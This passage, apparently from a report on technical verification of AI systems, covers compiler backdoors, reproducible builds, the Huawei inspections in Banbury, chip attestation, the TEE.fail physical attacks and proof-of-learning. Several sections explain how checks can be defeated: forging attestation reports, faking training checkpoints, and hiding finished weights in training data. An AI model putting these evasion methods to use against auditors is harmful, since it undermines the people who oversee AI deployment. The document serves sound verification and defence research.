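According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried a compiler that inserted a back door on an experimental victim, who missed the back door even after examining the binaries. The compiler had also corrupted the victim's tool for examining them.

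### Reproducible builds

An inspector can detect a swap like the one at SolarWinds by compiling the source again on another computer and comparing the results. Ordinary builds rarely match because compilers often record the time and the name of the folder they ran in, and because the order in which a computer lists its files can change the layout of the binary. To make a build reproducible, programmers fix the recorded date, sort the file lists and specify the exact version of every tool. Anyone with the source code then gets the same binary, bit for bit, and can compare its hash with the maker's. Volunteers at Debian, a large Linux distribution, have made the great majority of its packages reproducible.

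Rebuilding from the right source code would have exposed the SolarWinds swap, but rebuilding xz from the tampered archive would have given everyone the same tampered binary, so the back door would have stayed hidden. Rebuilders therefore have to start from exactly the code that reviewers read. Even then, they can all get the same tampered binary if they all use the same corrupted compiler.

### Diverse double-compiling

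Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presented a test for corrupted compilers. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler's binary and *s* is its source code. The tester also needs *T*, a compiler from somebody else, and compiles twice:

*X* = *T*(*s*), then *Y* = *X*(*s*)

The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with *T* to produce a new compiler, *X*. The tester then compiles the same source with *X* and compares the result, *Y*, with *A*.

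*X* will not match *A*, because *T* and *A* turn the same source into different instructions. But if *A* was faithfully compiled from *s*, *X* and *A* both do what *s* specifies, so they should produce identical output from identical input. The original maker produced *A* by compiling *s* with the compiler itself, and the tester produced *Y* by compiling *s* with *X*, so *Y* should equal *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's trick, *X* will not contain it, and *Y* will differ from *A*.

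*T* can be slow, or even contain back doors, as long as this source code doesn't trigger them. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on TinyCC (a small C compiler), a Lisp compiler and GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

A mismatch can have harmless causes, such as a compiler whose output varies from run to run. Even when the results match, the test shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, which someone still has to read. The tester also needs that source, so the method does not work on closed-source compilers.

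### Signed releases and public logs

A device that checks signatures will reject an update its maker hasn't signed. But the corrupted SolarWinds updates had valid signatures, because the company had signed them without knowing what they contained. A maker can also deliberately sign a special version for one customer, perhaps under government orders, and send everyone else the normal one.

A public log makes this kind of targeted release harder to hide. The maker adds the hash of every release to a list from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed, and devices refuse software whose hash isn't listed. The maker can still release a malicious version, but doing so leaves a permanent record that employees, customers or an auditor can ask about.

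These logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. The operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator needs only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes. For a million releases that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

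A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one of them only to the victim. To prevent this, independent witnesses can sign each root, and devices can reject any root with too few signatures. Google developed logs of this kind for the certificates that identify websites, and the Go programming language now uses one for software packages. These logs work only if somebody examines the entries, and the hash of a closed binary gives them little to examine. With reproducible builds, anyone who has the source can rebuild each release and check it against the log.

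### Huawei's source code in Banbury

British officials spent years trying to match Huawei's secret source code to its products, and published unusually detailed accounts of the difficulties. In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the roughly 40 staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code and equipment in a secure building. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products they evaluated.

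An Oversight Board, set up in 2014, reported every year to the government's national security adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters could not interfere with the centre. The centre's staff normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, they delayed giving Huawei the details of a particularly serious flaw so that British networks could protect themselves first, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

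The centre first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011. It failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code, covering the features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, so the centre's staff had worked with incomplete source code for about six years. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

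Even with the full code, staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) struggled to rebuild Huawei's products. They aimed for "binary equivalence", meaning that they could explain any differences between their build and the shipped version. By early 2018, they and Huawei had managed this for one of four trial products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* records that British phone companies could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products.

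The way Huawei compiled its software made builds hard to reproduce. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier builds and several copies of the same tools. Some compilers gave different results from one run to the next, or optimised the code differently depending on the machine's settings. The centre could not recreate many of these environments, and by 2019 it and the NCSC thought Huawei should redesign the whole process.

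A main reason the board offered only "limited assurance" in 2018 was that it could not trace the code in Banbury to the software in the networks. In 2019, the board gave more weight to the poor quality of the code itself. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

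Some of the code was also misleading. Huawei required programmers to use safe versions of certain memory-copying functions, which check that the data will fit. The centre found places where programmers had redefined the safe function's name to call the unsafe function. The board suspected that some of them were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it. Finding this took careful reading, and a perfect match between source and binary would not have revealed it.

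The inspections were still valuable. In 2018, the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. The board said it could offer even limited assurance only because this work had given people in Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded that the board's report had shown its equipment to have no back doors, which overstated the findings. The NCSC's view concerned only the defects that the centre had found, and the centre could not yet establish which source code most of the equipment was running.

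By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight builds, and it matched eight more in 2020. But Huawei was preparing these builds as a special project for Britain, so the board doubted they would continue. Britain's four mobile operators also used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* reported progress on binary equivalence but no overall improvement in software quality.

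American sanctions then threatened the inspections. New export rules in May 2020 appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to the centre, which was legally part of Huawei. The NCSC concluded that its safeguards could not work while this lasted, and in November Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not under sanctions. The NCSC also considered ways Huawei might keep supplying Britain, including building equipment and new chip-design tools largely without American technology. It called this "a truly Herculean task" and warned that the centre might be unable to gain confidence in the results.

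The British government later ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). It published no reports from the Huawei oversight board after 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, and has since closed the board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. There is therefore no recent public account of whether Huawei's builds match.

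An AI company that lets inspectors read its code in a secure room could face similar problems. The board regarded matching builds as a normal by-product of good software engineering, so inspectors could reasonably demand them before reading the code.

### Shared reviews of device firmware

Cloud companies must decide whether to trust the firmware in thousands of devices from many makers. In a post for the security firm IOActive (2023), a former security chief at Microsoft's cloud business recalled that every device had to be assessed before it could enter a data centre, which became hard to sustain as the number of devices grew. In October 2023, the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-centre designs, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme, which lets many customers rely on the same review.

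The device maker hires an approved reviewer. According to NCC Group, a security firm that carries out these reviews, each one starts with a threat model, a description of what attackers might try to do. The reviewer then examines the firmware. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) explains that the maker receives a confidential full report, while cloud companies and the programme get a short, digitally signed report for publication. For the most sensitive parts of a chip, such as the block that holds its long-term secrets, IOActive recommends reviewing the RTL as well. When the maker updates the firmware, the reviewer can examine only the changes.

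Microsoft describes the reviewer's signature as attesting to a component's quality, but NCC Group says that no device passes or fails, and that the programme assures customers only that someone carried out a review in a standard way. NCC Group's description is safer to rely on, because the programme had no specific requirements for each type of device in its first two years. The Open Compute Project added these in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

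The short report includes a hash of the firmware, which a customer can compare with the hash of the firmware in a device. Matching hashes show that the device runs the reviewed code only if the reviewer has also confirmed that the source code produces that binary. Otherwise, like the British phone companies in 2018, customers can't tell whether their devices run the code that was reviewed.

Reviewers can publish much more when the source code is public. Microsoft paid NCC Group (2023) to review the firmware of Caliptra, the open security block for data-centre chips, and NCC Group released a full 71-page report. Anyone who doubts a finding can check it against the code. Most makers keep their code private, partly because they fear helping attackers and competitors, so their customers have to trust the reviewer.

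### Open and closed software on an Nvidia accelerator

Nvidia's Linux driver includes kernel modules, which run inside the operating system with full access to the machine. In May 2022, Nvidia began publishing source code for these modules under licences that let anyone copy and change it. By September 2026, Nvidia's documentation listed the open-source modules as the only ones that support Blackwell and newer chips. Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data and code from the machine's owner, also requires the open-source modules. An auditor examining a protected AI service on a current Nvidia chip can therefore read the source code for this part of the driver.

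However, the open modules depend on closed firmware. Nvidia chips since the Turing generation of 2018 contain a small extra processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP). In *Open Source?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2025) wrote that Nvidia had moved much of the chip's low-level control from the driver to firmware on this processor. The comment is weak evidence because its author is pseudonymous, but a size comparison on the blog threedots.ovh is consistent with it. The closed driver's main component is 44 megabytes and its open equivalent is 6.3 megabytes, although firmware stored inside the closed file accounts for some of the difference.

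The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Even Nouveau, an independent driver written by volunteers, has to use Nvidia's GSP firmware on recent Nvidia chips. People who build the open modules themselves must also pair them with firmware and libraries from the same Nvidia release, according to a note in Debian's copy of the source.

AI programs reach the kernel modules through other driver libraries, which were still closed in 2026. So were cuBLAS and cuDNN, which do much of the mathematics in AI models. A reply in *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum about an older driver, said there were no known plans to publish other parts of the driver. Nvidia has published some related tools, including CUTLASS (a collection of code for matrix multiplication), NCCL (which moves data between chips) and the agent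 that customers install for its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service.

| Part of the software | What Nvidia publishes | What an auditor can do | What a forking developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Source code | Read the code and have the operator install a fresh build | Change them, but only for use with Nvidia's firmware and libraries |
| Firmware on the chip | Signed binaries | Check the hash and signature, and test how the chip behaves | Very little, since the chip rejects altered firmware |
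| Driver libraries and the compiler for the chip's own instructions | Binaries | Check the hashes and test the behaviour | Write a replacement |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Binaries | Compare their results with those of other libraries | Write a replacement, perhaps starting from CUTLASS |
| CUTLASS and NCCL | Source code | Read and rebuild them | Copy and change them |

AMD did fork NCCL, turning it into a version for its own chips called RCCL.

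An auditor can't establish what the accelerator runs by checking only the installed files, because part of the compiling often happens on the server. Many AI programs contain intermediate code that Nvidia's driver translates into the chip's own instructions when the program starts. PyTorch, an open-source framework widely used to build and run models, can also generate new code while a model is running. An auditor could ask the operator to compile everything beforehand, then repeat the compilation on another machine and compare hashes. A match would be good evidence that the operator had not tampered with the code, but the auditor would still have to trust Nvidia's compiler, because nobody can apply Wheeler's test to it without its source code.

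### What AMD publishes

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data-centre accelerators, publishes considerably more. Its kernel driver is part of Linux. ROCm, its software for running AI and scientific programs, includes open-source driver libraries, mathematics libraries such as rocBLAS and MIOpen, and a compiler. The compiler's source covers the last step, which produces the chip's instructions, and AMD publishes manuals that explain those instructions.

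An auditor can therefore follow a calculation from PyTorch down to the instructions the chip receives, and rebuild the software. Someone could also try Wheeler's test on the compiler. A developer who finds an error in a mathematics library can correct it and run the new version without asking AMD.

AMD's firmware is still closed and distributed as signed binaries, including the code that starts the chip, manages its power and schedules its work. With either company's accelerator, an auditor has to rely on the maker or a hired reviewer for assurance about the first software the chip runs.

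## Chips that sign reports about the software they run

Remote attestation lets an auditor check what software a distant machine is running. As the machine starts, the chip hashes its software and signs the result with a key that the software cannot read, so tampered software can't just send back the expected hash. The auditor can then compare the signed hash with the one they got by rebuilding the program from its source code.

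### How remote attestation works

Each chip gets a unique secret key in the factory. The key is stored in the root of trust, a small part of the chip that also checks the first code to run. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the machine starts, the root of trust hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware hashes the next piece of code before handing over control, and so on up to the application. Engineers call these hashes measurements. Many chips add them to a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. Each new measurement *m* changes the register's value from *r* to

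*r′* = H(*r* ∥ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the loading order. A malicious program can't restore the expected value afterwards, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

The verifier, which may be an auditor or a program on a user's phone, sends the machine a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the measurements. Without the number, the operator could change the software and then resend a report signed before the change.

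The operator might also get a valid report from one machine and send the verifier's data to another. To prevent this, the protected software creates a temporary pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the report, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*. The verifier encrypts her data with that key, so only the software described in the report can read it.

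Finally, the verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software she is willing to trust. If both checks pass, she sends her data or accepts the machine's answer. The chip also signs reports about malicious software, so attestation protects only people who check the report and act on it.

If the software is open and its build is reproducible, the verifier can compute the reference values herself. For secret software, she has to get them from the developer, and a match then shows only that "something with this digest" is running (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

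### Nvidia's accelerators

Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its Hopper generation of data-centre chips, which includes the H100 accelerator. The accelerator depends on the server's main processor, where the application starts. This processor, made by Intel or AMD, first creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the operator does not have. Software in the virtual machine then checks the accelerator.

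Nvidia has documented little of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked it out by intercepting communications between Nvidia's software and an H100. Nvidia burns an identity key into each chip. At start-up, the chip combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which signs its reports. The virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates leading back to Nvidia and checks with an Nvidia server that they are all still valid. It then requests a report with 64 measurements and downloads the permitted values from another Nvidia server. If they all match, the user can let the chip start work.

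Nvidia therefore supplies the key, the certificates, the firmware and the values that the firmware must match. An auditor can detect changes an operator makes to the firmware, but not a back door that Nvidia put there.

The operator could tap the connection between the main processor and the accelerator, so both ends encrypt the data they send over it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the Hopper-generation H100 does not encrypt its memory or the direct NVLink connections between accelerators, so confidential data passing between them has to take a slower route through the main processor. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Encrypting the links matters more, because the largest models need many accelerators, and reading the memory would mean opening the package and probably ruining the chip. Imamura lists Rubin, Blackwell's successor, among the chips that can run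 protected AI workloads.

The protection doesn't have to slow a model down much. On Hopper, the overhead was under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost zero for one with 70 billion, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight Blackwell accelerators. With protection on, well-configured software answered requests 1–3% more slowly, and training slowed by 10–13%.

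Standard software often ran 30–40% slower. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor hands work to the accelerator. In a test program with 181 such handovers per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the work into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%. They did not test links between servers, which the largest models also need.

### What a matching report establishes

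Attestation can help the auditor from the earlier example, who tested a model and later wants to know whether a data centre is serving it. Imamura describes a set-up in which the chip measures an open-source serving program, which hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the report. The auditor can read the source code to confirm that the program does this. If the hash matches that of the file she tested, this machine has loaded the same model. The program can record the hidden instructions and sampling settings in the same way.

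But the report covers only one machine, so an operator could show the auditor an attested server and send its customers to other machines. To prevent this, each customer's device has to check a server's report before sending it anything. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the attestation that comes with each answer also covers the question, so a customer who gets a harmful answer can take the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced that answer.

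The measurements also show only what the machine loaded, so the report may stay the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program. A matching hash doesn't show that the auditor's tests were good.

Imamura proposes a way to learn more about a secret program than its hash. The developer gives the source code to two public programs, each running in a trusted execution environment. One compiles the code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the binary. The other runs audit tools on the code and signs a statement linking the same source hash to the results. If a machine later reports that binary's measurement, the verifier knows that the binary's source code produced those audit results, without seeing the source or the binary.

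This could have helped the inspectors in Banbury, who struggled for years to reproduce Huawei's builds. They would not have needed to if a trusted program had compiled Huawei's software and recorded which source code it used. But Huawei would have had to move its build process into that program, and the code would still have been poor.

Imamura has built only a small part of the system, a program that runs a security scanner on a Python script and signs the result. A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so a regulator would have to specify the audit in advance.

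### Private AI services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and lists them in a public log. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server has attested to running software in that log. Outside researchers can examine the same images, although most of the code is available only as binaries.

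The system originally ran on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using Nvidia accelerators, Intel processors and Titan, Google's security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the same requirements as before. For example, servers must not retain a user's data, staff must have no special access to a running machine, and attackers must not be able to single out one user's requests. But users now also have to trust hardware from Google, Intel and Nvidia.

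Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* notes that Apple still decides which software its devices accept. The public log cannot show that the listed software is free of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced that Apple had paid Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, $150,000 for finding one such flaw. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with full system privileges and redirect monitoring data. Attestation would not have warned users, because the flaw was in software that Apple had approved.

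Several smaller companies, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, sell access to models on attested servers. Microsoft's Azure has offered a preview of a similar service. The Azure service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the hidden instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). This would give the auditor most of what she needs.

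The biggest providers have been slower. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that customers could not get attested answers through the main model services of Google and Amazon. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic documented no such feature, although Anthropic has published a design for one. The paper estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. The small overheads on Blackwell support this estimate, since they remove the most obvious commercial reason for delay.

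### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Test questions lose much of their value once a developer has seen them, because they can end up in the training data, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. Auditors therefore want to keep their questions secret from developers, who want to keep their model weights secret too. A trusted execution environment can receive both in encrypted form, run the test and release only the score.

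Schnabl and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These protected environments could not use an accelerator, so the test was very slow. The table compares it with unprotected alternatives. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Equipment | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, protected | 1.84 | $5.80 |
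| Ordinary processor, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Nvidia accelerator, unprotected | 202 | $0.12 |

The protection reduced the speed by only a tenth, but it more than doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Running the test with protection cost about 48 times as much as running it on the accelerator. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times compares the accelerator with the unprotected processor. They expect an overhead of as little as five times with an accelerator that supports confidential computing.

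The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a quantized version. Their design lets the developer deploy the full model based on that test, with a signed record that the quantized version was made from it. This is risky because quantization can change a model's behaviour. Testing the version that customers will use would be safer.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, an old open-weight model, and five rows of test data. This time Gemini ran on a protected H100. The questions, about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, came from a secret reserve held by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. No model had processed them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI),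 a non-profit, encrypted the questions and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia and did not measure it.

Each side had to prevent the other's software from leaking its secrets. In the intended design, each side approves all the code before it runs. Each may black out sensitive passages in its own code, but those passages can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google could not rewrite Gemini's software to meet this condition without a major engineering effort, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect.

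Google also owned the data centre and ran the service that verified the attestation report. The arrangement protected the questions well against an accidental leak, but AVERI and MLCommons still had to trust Google not to take them deliberately. A different cloud company and an independent verifier would have made the test more convincing. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was now legal agreements and code review, not computing costs.

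### The maker's keys and closed firmware

Anyone with a copy of a chip's secret key can forge its reports. Flashbots' *ZTEE* explains that makers commonly generate the key outside the chip and then burn it in, so they could keep a copy. A chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise, as Apple's security chips do. Users then don't have to trust the maker to delete its copy, but they still have to trust that the chip generates the key as the maker claims.

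The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, warns that a government could use secret legal orders to get the keys from a chip maker and access to the encrypted data from a cloud company. The engineer admits to speculating about whether Intel and AMD keep the necessary keys. But outsiders can't rule it out, which is a serious drawback for a foreign government that wants to rely on American chips.

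The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same firmware, which stops a cloud operator from preparing a special version for one victim. This doesn't help against a mistake that affects everyone. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check the signatures on their microcode, the lowest-level code in a processor. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could load malicious microcode beneath AMD's protection.

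Gu and colleagues found smaller gaps in Nvidia's system. The H100 encrypted the content of commands from the main processor, but left much of the accompanying information readable, so the operator could follow some of the accelerator's activity. The operator might also be able to reorder or repeat commands. The operator could still read 1,042 of the chip's internal control settings, and Nvidia has not explained what most of them do. Gu and colleagues could not judge how well the system protected some of the most important transfers, because Nvidia's driver libraries are closed-source.

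Makers can correct many of these flaws with new firmware. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject machines that have not installed the update. Imamura adds that any audit certificate from a vulnerable machine then becomes invalid, and the developer has to run the audit again.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

Updates cannot fix the attacks that researchers published in September and October 2025. The most far-reaching, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), requires physical access to a server. It extracted the keys that fully updated Intel machines use to sign attestation reports, and an attacker with such a key can forge a valid report about any software. The attack also broke the confidentiality of AMD's newest protected virtual machines.

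Nvidia's protection also failed, because it depends on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. They then ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

The equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000, and companies that relied on these protections had often dismissed such attacks as laboratory exercises. A few weeks earlier, WireTap, an attack on an older generation of Intel servers, had cost about the same as this one.

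The chip makers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's protections are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any countermeasures. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

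Attestation is still useful to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because guards and access controls make it hard for an outsider to attack the machines. It is much less reliable for an auditor checking on the owner of a data centre, because the owner has unlimited access to the machines and a motive to forge the reports. Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the machines that produce audit certificates.

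### Knowing who holds the chip

Since TEE.fail, several projects have started to check where a chip is or who controls it, as well as checking its report. Some accept only individual processors that they know are in a secure building. Apple similarly keeps a public record of every Google machine in its expanded service, and can add entries but not remove them, according to a statement quoted by Wccftech.

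An ordinary attestation report does not show who has the chip. The Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the firmware binaries for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could run the same firmware on an Intel server at home and get a matching report. Microsoft signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in Azure, but outsiders cannot confirm that the software underneath matches the source code Microsoft published. Amazon signs the reports for its Nitro Enclaves itself, so users have to trust Amazon for everything, as Schnabl and colleagues did in their experiment.

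Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. If someone steals a key, the operator can reset the processor to give it a new identity, and verifiers can reject reports under the old one. The standard is optional, and the necessary tools were not yet available when the engineer wrote the essay in 2026.

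Auditors can also repeat a test on several kinds of protected hardware, so that an attacker must break all of them to forge the same false result on each. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three systems, the chance of breaking all three is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.1%. The true chance would be higher, because one attack can break several systems, as TEE.fail did with Intel and AMD processors. Repeating the test also makes theft more likely, because the attacker needs to break only one system to steal the weights or the questions. Under the same assumptions, the chance of that rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, about 27%. Repeating the test therefore makes most sense for open-weight models and published questions, where there is little to steal.

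None of these measures is enough if an AI company runs its own data centre, because it would be vouching for its own machines. Its auditor would need either someone else to guard the machines or evidence that does not depend on the hardware.

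## Proving how a model was trained and which model answered

An auditor who distrusts the owner of a data centre can check the calculations instead of the machines. She can repeat some of them on her own equipment, compare the results with what the claimed model would have produced, or ask for a mathematical proof. Each method works best if the developer first publishes hashes of its data, code and weights, so that it cannot secretly change them once it knows what she will check.

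### Rerunning parts of a training run

A developer that wants its training to be checkable keeps a training transcript. This contains the code, the settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. An auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares the result with the developer's.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues set out this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to help companies prove ownership of stolen models and check training work done on other people's computers. Suppose *W*<sub>*t*</sub> is a checkpoint, *W*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> is the next one, *k* training steps later, and *W′*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> is the verifier's own result. The segment passes if

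*d*(*W*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>, *W′*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>) < *δ*

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance *δ* is necessary because reruns on AI chips rarely match exactly. According to cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), the verifier sets it about a hundred times smaller than the average distance between two models trained separately on the same data with the same settings.

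Forgers can exploit the tolerance. A thief who has only the final weights can invent a starting point and place fake checkpoints along a straight line from there to the stolen weights, each within *δ* of the next. She then makes up training data that barely changes the weights. When the verifier reruns a segment from one fake checkpoint, the weights hardly move, so they are still close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

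Zhang and colleagues published an attack of this kind. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that it worked only with lax settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10% tolerance, which the verifier can refuse. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked with stricter settings. To save time, the verifier in the 2021 method reran only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the assumption that fakes would contain big jumps. A forger who knows this can include a few large, genuine changes for the verifier to check, and fake the rest. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

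*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a scheme for checking which data produced a given set of weights. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, so that it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint fits the latest training examples unusually well, because models briefly overfit to data they have just seen. This test can expose data that the developer's training transcript lists but the model never saw. The scheme caught every attack known from earlier research.

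The verifier also has to read the training code, because rerunning it would not expose every trick. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one in which the "training" program overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data, so a rerun would reproduce the result perfectly.

*SciCheck* (2026) makes forgery harder in two ways. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes a single hash covering all its checkpoints. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which segments to rerun. The developer cannot predict which segments will be chosen, and after the selection it can delete the checkpoints not needed for the rerun. The verifier also measures the error relative to how far the segment moved the weights. This should defeat the straight-line forgery, because an error as large as the step counts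 as 100%, however small the step.

The verifier needs the developer's weights, data and code, which are valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes rerunning segments in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests that individual chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of their memory, which by its estimate could be feasible in one to five years. The snapshots would help show that the transcript matches what the chips did.

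### Why the same computation gives different numbers

Computers store fractions and very large numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. An accelerator divides each long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once.

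A tiny difference can determine which of two almost equally likely words a language model picks, and all the text after that may change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and gave 80 different answers.

The engineers who ran that experiment removed much of the variation by rewriting the model's kernels, the small programs that run on the accelerator, so that they always add numbers in the same order. A verifier with the same software and type of chip can then demand an exact match. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 accelerators in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Larger models are harder because developers often split each layer across several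 chips, which must then add up their partial results. The available deterministic settings cut the speed of that communication by 64–89%.

An exact match is harder still if the verifier has a different type of chip. In Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the developer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded borderline cases. The verifier uses this record to round the same way and gets identical numbers. The method worked on GPT-2, but training a frontier model would produce a far longer record. Without an exact match, the verifier has to decide how much difference between the results is normal.

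### Detecting a swapped or compressed model

A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped its model can compare the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy. This needs no help from the provider, but its accuracy varies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a simple program that analyses short sequences of letters. The program's AUC, the chance that it rates a random sample from a swapped model as more suspicious than a random honest one, was 0.99 or higher for quantised (compressed) versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For the 8-billion version, the AUC was 0.45 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

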